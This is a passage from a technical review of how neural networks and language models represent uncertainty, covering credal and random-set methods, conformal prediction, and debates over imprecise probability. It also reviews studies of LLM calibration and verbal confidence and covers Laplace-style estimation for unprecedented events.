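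A *random-set neural network* assigns probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a die that has its 1 and 2 faces covered. When a covered face comes up, an observer knows only that the result is 1 or 2, so the pair gets a probability of 1/3, which isn't divided between the two numbers. Similarly, a network might give 0.5 to "cat", 0.4 to "cat or dog" and 0.1 to "truck". The probability of a cat is then between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how much of the 0.4 belongs to it. To make a single prediction, the network splits the 0.4 equally, which gives 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog.

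Ten classes can form 1,024 groups, and 100 classes can form about 10³⁰. Manchingal and colleagues therefore select groups of classes that look alike. They use 20 groups for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models, with tokens as the classes.

In some tests, the intervals were much wider for unfamiliar pictures. The average width for the most likely class was 0.007 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.260 on photographs of house numbers. The difference was slight in the ImageNet test, where the average width was 0.238 on ImageNet images and 0.272 on a collection of unfamiliar photographs.

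These widths probably don't measure ignorance, because a wide interval doesn't lower the training loss. For each picture, the network learns to output 1 for every group that contains the right class and 0 for every other group. If 70% of blurred pictures of a certain kind show cats and 30% show dogs, the loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat or dog". The interval's width is then 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0, and it is also zero when the outputs match the observed shares in a small training set. Wide intervals probably appear on strange pictures because the outputs are trained separately and those for single classes no longer sum to the output for their group. The intervals can therefore be useful for detecting such pictures, as with evidential networks, but this doesn't make their widths correct.

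### Measuring the size of a set

One common measure of a set's epistemic uncertainty is its *upper entropy* (the highest entropy of any distribution in the set) minus its *lower entropy* (the lowest). For a probability interval of 0.3 to 0.7, the upper entropy is 0.693 (at 0.5) and the lower entropy is 0.611 (at either end), so the difference is 0.082. Caprio and colleagues treat the lower entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the upper entropy as total uncertainty.

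The difference between upper and lower entropy is a poor measure of how wide a set of probabilities is. It is 0.325 for the interval from 0 to 0.1, about four times its value for the much wider interval from 0.3 to 0.7. It is 0.693 for both 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1, although the second interval contains the first. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that a set can grow without changing its upper or lower entropy.

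Another option is to compute the gap between the highest and lowest probability of each group of outcomes and take the largest gap. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* calls this the *maximum mean imprecision*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the width of the interval, which is 0.4 for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

The *generalized Hartley measure* counts undivided probability, giving more weight to larger groups. It multiplies the probability given to each group by the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes in the group, and adds up the results. If the probability of "yes" is between 0.3 and 0.7, then "yes" and "no" each get 0.3 and the remaining 0.4 is undivided between them, so the measure is 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4. The calculation has to cover every possible group, which makes it impractical for hundreds of classes.

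### Sets and distributions from the same networks

Comparisons between credal methods and Bayesian ones usually involve different networks, so a better score may just come from a better network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this by building a set and a distribution from the same predictions. They gave each prediction equal weight in the distribution and used the lowest and highest probability for each class to form the set. They used six kinds of network, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and trained each ten times per setting.

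They compared three measures for each representation. The Wasserstein measure, which is for distributions, adds up the distances from the predictions to the single prediction that makes this total smallest. The scores for unfamiliar pictures below are the probability that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a familiar one. The last column is the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the network declines to classify a growing share of the images it is most uncertain about.

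| Measure | Built from | House numbers | Ships from other sources | Accuracy when declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information term | distribution | 0.766 | 0.869 | 0.981 |
| Variance for each class | distribution | 0.769 | 0.866 | 0.982 |
| Wasserstein measure | distribution | 0.817 | 0.882 | 0.982 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | set | 0.830 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | set | 0.804 | 0.877 | 0.982 |
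| Entropy difference | set | 0.780 | 0.852 | 0.976 |

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. On house numbers, the best set measure beat the best distribution measure by 0.013 and the worst set measure by 0.050. Still, the generalized Hartley measure was significantly better than all five others on that task for every kind of network. When networks could decline to classify uncertain CIFAR-10 images, the Wasserstein measure won most comparisons, by tiny margins. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither representation is better in general.

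The design makes the comparison fair but limits what a set could add. The set contains no information beyond the original predictions, and it leaves out how many networks gave each answer. Like an ensemble's disagreement, the width of an interval does not reflect mistakes that all the networks share. The tasks also measure unfamiliarity and error, not whether a probability is well founded, so the results have little bearing on ambiguity.

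### A bet on an interval

A set of probabilities can lead to a different decision than a distribution over them. Suppose a network gives an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.45. Under a distribution over that range with a mean of 0.5, the expected gain is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the buyer should buy the ticket. Under the maxmin rule, which judges an action by its worst case over the set, the expected gain is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the buyer should decline.

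Now suppose a second ticket, also for 0.45, pays 1 if the event does not happen. The probability of that is also between 0.3 and 0.7, so maxmin rejects this ticket too. But the two tickets together cost 0.90 and pay 1 for certain, so the predictor has turned down a sure gain of 0.10 by judging each ticket separately.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses such pairs of bets to argue that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. In his version, the bets come one straight after the other, the person knows about both in advance, and nothing changes their opinion in between. Elga argues that no perfectly rational person would reject both bets, but that the natural rules for acting on an interval of probabilities allow this.

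One reply is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval. This secures the gain, but Elga points out that it defeats the purpose of having an interval. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see why it should support paying up to exactly $45 for a $100 ticket. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead accepts the consequence and says that a rational person need not use the same distribution for both choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably.

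A person who follows maxmin can still avoid the problem by looking ahead. If they hold only the first ticket, their worst-case expected loss is 0.15. Holding both guarantees a gain of 0.10, so under maxmin they would go on to buy the second. If they decline the first ticket, they would decline the second as well and gain nothing, so they should buy both.

This seems a good answer to the example, although it doesn't work for Levi's more permissive rule. It also means that software using intervals should evaluate related decisions together. If the second offer comes as a surprise, turning down the first was ordinary caution.

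### When learning a fact widens the interval

Foresight is harder to rely on when information arrives between choices. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls. The probability of heads is exactly 0.5, and the probability of black, *q*, is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A truthful observer then reports that either the coin landed heads and the ball is black, or the coin landed tails and the ball is yellow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

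0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = *q*.

The interval for heads has widened from the single value 0.5 to 0.3–0.7, an effect called *dilation*. If the observer had reported the opposite, the probability would be 1 − *q*, which covers the same range. The person therefore knows in advance that either report will widen the interval.

The range of probabilities for heads widens because, after the report, "heads" and "black" are the same event, so a person with no precise probability for black can't have one for heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an interval leaves out information about the underlying set, and that this matters for dilation. Here, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of one half before the report, but the distributions differ in how the report changes that probability.

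Dilation causes trouble for decisions. Before the report, buying a ticket on heads for 0.45 has an expected gain of 0.05 under every distribution in the set. After either report, its worst-case expected gain is −0.15, so maxmin rejects it. Someone who will choose by maxmin after the report therefore has a reason to pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing it. Paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, and Bradley and Steele (2016) examine this conflict in *Can free evidence be bad?*

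The person could resolve in advance to buy the ticket anyway, as with the exchange of bets on Ellsberg's urn, but would have to override maxmin to do so once the report arrives. So dilation is a better objection to reapplying maxmin after each piece of evidence than to using sets of probabilities at all.

### Where the set comes from

A more practical difficulty is that someone has to choose the set of priors. The interval may never narrow if the set includes every prior that the evidence doesn't rule out, even though that choice might seem the most honest. After 100 heads in a row, a prior equivalent to having already seen a million tails still gives the next head a probability of about 0.01%, and one equivalent to a billion tails gives even less. With all such priors in the set, the interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many times the coin is tossed. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism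 and Global Belief Inertia* examines this failure to learn.

The designer therefore has to exclude stubborn priors, and deciding which priors are too stubborn is a matter of judgement. In the earlier example, each prior was worth ten tosses, and the interval after 50 heads in 100 tosses was 0.47 to 0.53. If each prior had been worth 1,000 tosses with the same shares of heads, the interval would have been 0.23 to 0.77.

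The width of an ensemble interval depends on a similar choice, the number of networks. An extra network can widen the range of predictions but never narrow it. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five networks and 4.5 for fifty. Going from five networks to fifty therefore almost doubles the expected width, even with the same training data.

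*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit by using *relative likelihood*, and does so without training an ensemble. For a coin, relative likelihood means keeping every bias that makes the observed tosses at least a chosen fraction as likely as the best-fitting bias does. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, a fraction of one-half gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.56, and a fraction of 1% gives 0.35 to 0.65. The interval narrows with more data at either setting, so it can reflect ignorance that comes from limited data. However, the same tosses would give the same interval for a coin from the box with known contents and a coin from the mystery box, because the calculation doesn't use what anyone knows about the boxes.

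### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* takes the size of its sets from data, and it returns a set of outcomes instead of a set of probabilities. To get sets that contain the right class 90% of the time, a designer can follow these steps:

1. Train a classifier and set aside 99 labelled examples that it has not seen.
2. Score each example by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right class.
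3. Find the 90th-smallest score.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than that.

The guarantee requires the 99 examples and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from a single population meet this condition. When this condition holds, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 (ignoring ties), so it is among the 90 smallest with 90% probability. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one just returns longer lists.

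If the examples come from a sports clinic and the new patient from a nursing home, the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If half the nursing-home scans have scores above the threshold, the sets will contain the right answer only half the time. Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over all patients. If four-fifths of patients have clear scans, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of them and only 70% of the rest.

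Caprio and colleagues also point out that the size of a conformal set grows with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A set containing both "cast" and "no cast" may result from an ambiguous scan or from a classifier that has learned nothing.

A 90% guarantee needs at least nine exchangeable examples, and an event without precedent may have none. With fewer than nine, the method has to return every listed outcome, which for the geoengineering question is "yes or no".

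### Outcomes outside the set

A credal set can express ambiguity if the designer knows the ambiguity exists. On the geoengineering question, a designer with no basis for choosing a prior can include a wide range of priors, and the resulting wide interval reflects that lack of basis. Training does not reveal the ambiguity, because networks trained on the same historical record may agree closely and so give a narrow interval.

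A credal set over a fixed list of outcomes cannot express unawareness, because it gives probability 0 to anything outside the list, such as a blue ball in Ellsberg's urn. A CIFAR-10 network can give each of its ten classes a probability interval from 0 to 1, but "house number" still has an upper probability of 0. A random-set network can assign all its probability to the set of ten classes without dividing it among them, but this still implies that the picture shows one of the ten.

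## What a language model's stated confidence tracks

A classifier can only divide probability among its fixed classes, but a language model can describe its uncertainty in free text. It can write that a coin is fair, that it does not know a date, or that there is no sound basis for a probability. Researchers test whether such statements track anything by comparing them with two other signals of confidence.

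Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known bridge opened, and it answers "1931". The *token probability* is the probability the model gave to that text when generating it. *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match, so it is 60% if the model answers "1931" six times out of ten. *Verbalized confidence* is the certainty the model states, either as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("probably 1931").

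Token probability depends on the wording as well as the fact, because a model may split its probability between "1931" and "It opened in 1931". Companies often hide token probabilities from their customers. Measuring agreement requires many answers to the same question. Verbalized confidence needs only one answer and works with any model, which helps explain its popularity.

### From early tests to current models

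In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also showed a model its own answer and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the answer being "True". The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of chat models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence was usually too high, and suggested that models may be imitating how people express confidence.

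Later studies mostly use two scores. The *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. A model that states 90% on every question and gets 40% right has a calibration error of 0.50. The *discrimination score* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both scores are necessary, because a model that states 40% every time and is right 40% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

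Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared several signals on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. To turn hedges such as "I believe" into numbers, they trained a small network on people's ratings of similar sentences. These are the discrimination scores for five of the models:

| Model | Hedges, unprompted | Hedges, on request | Stated number | Agreement |
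|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Agreement was the best signal on average across the study, but the best signal varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative when the prompt asked for them, but its stated numbers were no better than guessing. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Stated numbers were also badly calibrated, with errors of 0.43 for GPT-5, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.68 for Llama 4 Maverick. The discrimination scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they partly measure whether a model declines the right questions.

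All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason improved both its hedges and its numerical confidence. Small models do worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

It is not always clear how uncertain a model should be about a factual question. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) avoided this problem in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* by using short logical stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model is asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, and the best answer is that it might be. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 300 stories like this and 150 that settle the question.

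The model expressed certainty in 14% of the unsettled stories when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high because the prompt asked about confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question", and a careful reader could be completely confident that the answer is "can't tell". Still, the result fits other evidence that numbers are an unreliable format for small models.

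### How models read and use words such as "unlikely"

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions, such as "possible", into probabilities, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave probabilities close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People also disagree with one another about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

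The upward shift was about two percentage points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive because it was barely significant under one prompt and disappeared under another.

A model may interpret "unlikely" as people do but use it differently in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026) compiled human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and data set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they were worse than guessing.

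Duan and colleagues therefore learn a separate value for each expression from a model's record. If a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "very likely", its users should read the phrase as 60%, whatever people mean by it. This method greatly improved on others that need only one answer. But the learned value describes past accuracy on certain types of question, so it may change for other types.

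Researchers can also compare a model's hedges with how consistently it answers when asked the same question several times. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for three open models, using a score that is 1 when hedges match consistency perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59.

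Fine-tuning helped much more. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question and measured what share of the other answers agreed with each one. They inserted a hedge to match that share, such as "likely" for 55–70%, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. The best version scored between 0.71 and 0.79. For the model they checked, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

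This training teaches a model to hedge according to how much its answers agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to express certainty in it, just as an ensemble shows no disagreement when all its members make the same mistake.

### Chance: describing a coin and tossing one

Chance is easier to test than ignorance because the experimenter can set the true probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), the experimenters asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet it described the distribution correctly when asked.

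The model also failed without a stated target. It answered "heads" in 85% of coin flips and "7" in 97% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 10. Eight prompts, including one that named the bias and one that gave step-by-step instructions, all left large errors.

Changing how the software samples tokens can't fix this either. For some targets, the model's top answer scored more than 14 points above the next one. Softmax turns a 14-point gap into odds of about 1.2 million to one, whereas a 70-to-30 split needs a gap of only 0.85.

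*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that ten of eleven models failed every test when each draw came from a separate request. They did somewhat better when they wrote many draws in one response, because they could adjust later draws to balance earlier ones.

Models sometimes favor the less probable outcome. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small Qwen model given a description of a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time assigned "heads" a probability of 68%. The probability of a word therefore should not be read as the probability of the event it describes.

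Much of the failure seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo 2, an open model, through each stage of this training and measured how much probability would have to move to match the target. That amount rose from 0.24 before the training to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences, and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers.

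Rewarding one answer at a time may be part of the reason. Suppose one answer to a question is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Always giving the first earns an average reward of 0.60, while giving each answer as often as it is right earns 0.52. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the error also grew at the stage that used only example answers.

Arabi and colleagues instead reward a model based on the mix of answers in a group of draws. Each draw's reward is twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and that outcome's frequency among the other draws. If the target is 30% heads but the other draws are 60% heads, another "heads" gets −0.6 and "tails" gets +0.6. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the target.

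*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reduces the bias by having the model accept or reject tosses from another source. To turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 30% of the time, the model should accept every tails and three-sevenths of the heads. It still has to choose those heads at random, so the method makes the random choice easier but doesn't eliminate it.

The prompts in these tests usually contained the probabilities, so the successful descriptions are less impressive than they seem. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test of what a model has learned about chance. They asked GPT-4o for the distribution of American answers to 100 opinion questions, and about 22% of the probability in its answers would have had to move to match the real results. When the model instead answered as 100 different respondents, the figure was 46%.

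For models like these, stated probabilities are therefore a better guide to chance than agreement. If we measured confidence by agreement, we would conclude that GPT-4o was 85% sure how a fair coin would land.

### Ignorance: varied answers and hidden knowledge

For factual questions, agreement among repeated answers is more useful, because a model that lacks the answer often guesses differently each time. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar refined this measure as *semantic entropy* in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups.

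Suppose that of ten answers about the bridge, five are "1931", three are "It opened in 1931" and two are "1928". Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 1.03. Grouping the answers by meaning removes the variation that comes only from wording, leaving eight answers for 1931 and two for 1928, and the entropy falls to 0.50.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It measures only the spread of a model's answers, whatever the cause, so it does not detect an error that the model repeats every time, and it can be high when the model isn't ignorant. For example, a model may give a different right answer each time someone asks it to name a French city.

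Another 2024 paper led by Ahdritz, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tries to identify the cause of a model's uncertainty by comparing a small model with a much larger one. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is confident, the uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are uncertain, it counts as aleatoric. Both models may be uncertain after "Her favourite colour is", while a sentence about an obscure capital city may leave only the small one uncertain.

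Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear functions on the small model's internal activity to predict where the large model would be confident. The predictions were accurate, even on types of text not used in training. Another test, which needs no large model, puts a possible continuation into the prompt and checks whether the model repeats it. A model that lacks a fact tends to repeat the suggestion, while one that is uncertain because many continuations are plausible is less affected by it. Johnson and colleagues' paired training uses the same principle.

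These results suggest that a network's internal activity contains information about why it is uncertain. The standard is imperfect because it treats all of the large model's uncertainty as chance. The experiments also concern uncertainty about the next token, so they do not show that a model uses this information when it states its confidence.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a tentative one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* after its answer, and change the reward to

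*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, the squared-error version of a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. In general, if an answer is right with probability *p*, the model maximizes its average reward by stating *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

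Log loss would not work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. A model that stated 50% confidence in an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. It could score 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two paragraphs of text. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information to answer.

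| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination score | Calibration error on other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on six other data sets, with little effect on accuracy. It improved discrimination less than it seems to have, because the ordinary model's token probabilities already had a discrimination score of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated numbers. Their calibration error, however, was 0.36. The token probabilities thus already contained the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the training put it on the correct scale.

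Related methods differ mainly in where they apply the score. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence expressed during the reasoning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the reward over hypothetical users with different tolerances for error, each of whom wants an answer only if its confidence is high enough.

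None of this requires stated confidence to distinguish chance from ignorance. The best confidence to state is 50% both for a fair coin flip and for an obscure fact that the model gets right half the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Their tests also provide little evidence on the distinction, because most of the questions have fixed answers and so almost none of the uncertainty is due to chance. Distinguishing the two cases would require a second outcome, as in paired training.

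In principle, a model could represent ignorance by spreading its probability over the different numbers it might state, such as "10%" and "90%". *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to these probabilities and proves that its loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one number. This kind of loss penalizes such a spread, as with the evidential networks discussed earlier.

The text before the number could distinguish the cases more easily. Damani and colleagues' models write an analysis of their uncertainty, which might mention that the coin is fair or that a paragraph is missing. But the reward depends only on the answer and the number, so a wrong explanation isn't penalized if the number is right.

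### Ambiguity: intervals and vague words

A single number also can't show that a probability lacks a sound basis, but a model can state an interval instead. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked several models to estimate population statistics and give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adjusting the intervals afterwards with conformal prediction corrected this.

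Even a perfectly calibrated interval of this kind expresses ignorance, not ambiguity. A model might estimate with 95% probability that between 8% and 12% of adults have a certain illness. This estimate assumes a precise probability distribution over the possible percentages. Expressing ambiguity requires an interval for the probability itself, such as 0 to 2/3 for drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn.

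A simple separation test is to describe the box of coins with known contents and the mystery box to a model, then check whether it gives an interval only for a coin from the mystery box. The test should use unfamiliar examples, because the standard answer to Ellsberg's problem may be in the model's training data.

Training with a proper scoring rule does not encourage a model to state probability intervals. Suppose a model states an interval of 0.3 to 0.7. If the reward uses only the midpoint, the width has no effect. If the reward uses the worst value in the interval, the squared error is 0.49 whether or not the event occurs, while a single probability of 0.5 gets 0.25. The model would have to learn to state intervals from something else, such as written examples.

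*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates the interval instead of asking the model for it. It adds several small sets of trainable weights to one fixed language model and forms a credal set from the resulting predictions. The system gives a single answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 and its rival has 0.2 to 0.3, the system gives the first. If the rival's range extends to 0.55, it returns both. The interval's width still comes from disagreement between versions of the same model, so it has the same weakness as other ensemble intervals.

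Words may express ambiguity better than numbers. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models communicate uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out that vague expressions can be an advantage when precise probabilities are unavailable. However, a reader can't tell whether "possible" means a low probability, an even chance, or no basis for any probability.

### A report of an internal state, or an imitation of people?

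When a model writes "80% sure", the number might depend on an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, or it might just be what a person would typically write after such an answer.

The best evidence for an internal estimate comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, on trivia questions. They found that confidence first appears in the network's activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model has to state it.

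The researchers then copied the activity at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying it in the other direction raised the confidence, and copying it between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The activity also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did, so the model isn't simply converting those probabilities into words.

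Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features, or patterns of internal activity, that push Qwen3-4B towards hedging words such as "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences, and suppressing them reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. They found no corresponding features for certainty, which seems to be the model's default. In this account, overconfidence occurs when the uncertainty features are too weak to override that default.

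The same features changed 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers to "I don't know", but only one of 241 overconfident ratings on the numerical scale. In this model, verbal answers depend on the uncertainty features much more than numerical ratings do. The experiment covered one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so other models may differ.

Ulmer and colleagues describe how people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and sound more certain when they want to persuade. A model that learns from human text will learn these habits too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect such a learned style. That would help explain why hedges were almost unrelated to agreement in Eikema and colleagues' tests.

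Both accounts could be true. A model might have an internal signal for how confident a person would sound when giving a particular answer. Changing that signal would change the stated confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues observed. Gemma's stated confidence had a discrimination score of 0.71, so it contains some information about accuracy, but a model could get such a score by recognizing which questions people find hard.

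Training a model on an obscure fact until it answers reliably could help show whether its stated confidence depends on its own knowledge or imitates people's confidence. If it depends on the model's knowledge, the confidence should rise for that fact and not for equally obscure ones. If it imitates people's, the confidence should stay low.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes research by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found one pattern of activity related to calibration and another, geometrically independent of the first, related to stated confidence. This offers another way to reconcile the evidence, because a stated number can reflect a real internal state without reflecting the one that best predicts whether the answer is right.

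## Giving probability to outcomes that have never occurred

A language model can state a probability for an event that has never happened, but the number needs justification. Statisticians have three main ways to estimate a probability from a record that doesn't include the event. Each requires a different assumption about how the next case resembles the earlier ones.

### Laplace's rule and the reference class

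If an event has happened in *n* of *N* trials, Laplace's *rule of succession* gives it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2) on the next trial. An event that hasn't happened in 98 trials therefore gets a probability of 1/100. The rule treats the event like a coin from the box with the known contents, so it assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that every possible value of that chance was equally plausible at the start.

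The answer depends on which trials belong in the record. Suppose an engineer wants to know the probability that a certain dam will fail next year:

| Record | Years of operation | Failures | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| This dam | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| All dams by the same builder | 98 | 0 | 1% |
| All dams of this type in the country | 9,998 | 4 | 0.05% |

The dam belongs to all three groups, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here might be the builder's dams. For an event without precedent, the narrowest classes are empty, and the wider ones contain cases that may not be relevant.

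The geoengineering question shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. If an event has not happened in *N* years, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of *m*/(*N* + *m* + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next *m* years. With thirteen full years left before 2040, the probability of planetary-scale spraying by then is 38% if the record starts 20 years ago, 11% if it starts 100 years ago, and 0.3% if it starts 5,000 years ago. Someone could defend the shortest record because nobody had the technology for most of the longer ones, but then the choice of starting date mostly determines the probability.

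The probability also depends on how the outcomes are divided. For *t* possible outcomes, Laplace's rule gives an outcome seen *n* times in *N* observations a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + *t*). If the engineer divides "failure" into flooding, cracking and earthquake damage, there are four outcomes including "no failure". After 98 years without a failure, the three kinds of failure together get a probability of 3/102, or 2.9%, instead of 1%.

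### Types that nobody has seen

A list of outcomes may also be incomplete. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes an event that somebody considered and gave a probability of 0 from one that nobody had considered. For example, a naturalist in a new region may expect crows and then come across a giant panda.

In 1838, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding a category for "new species" to Laplace's list. If a naturalist knows of five species beforehand and has made 94 sightings, the probability that the next sighting is of a new species is 1/(94 + 5 + 1), or 1%. Zabell shows that an urn starting with five balls of different colours and one black ball produces the same probabilities. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour.

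Zabell's solution, which builds on work by the mathematician John Kingman, assigns probabilities to patterns of repetition, such as "a first species, a second species, then the first again", so nobody has to name the new species in advance. The main assumption is that the order of the sightings doesn't matter. But someone still has to choose how heavily to weight the black ball. If it counts as ten balls, the 1% becomes 9%.

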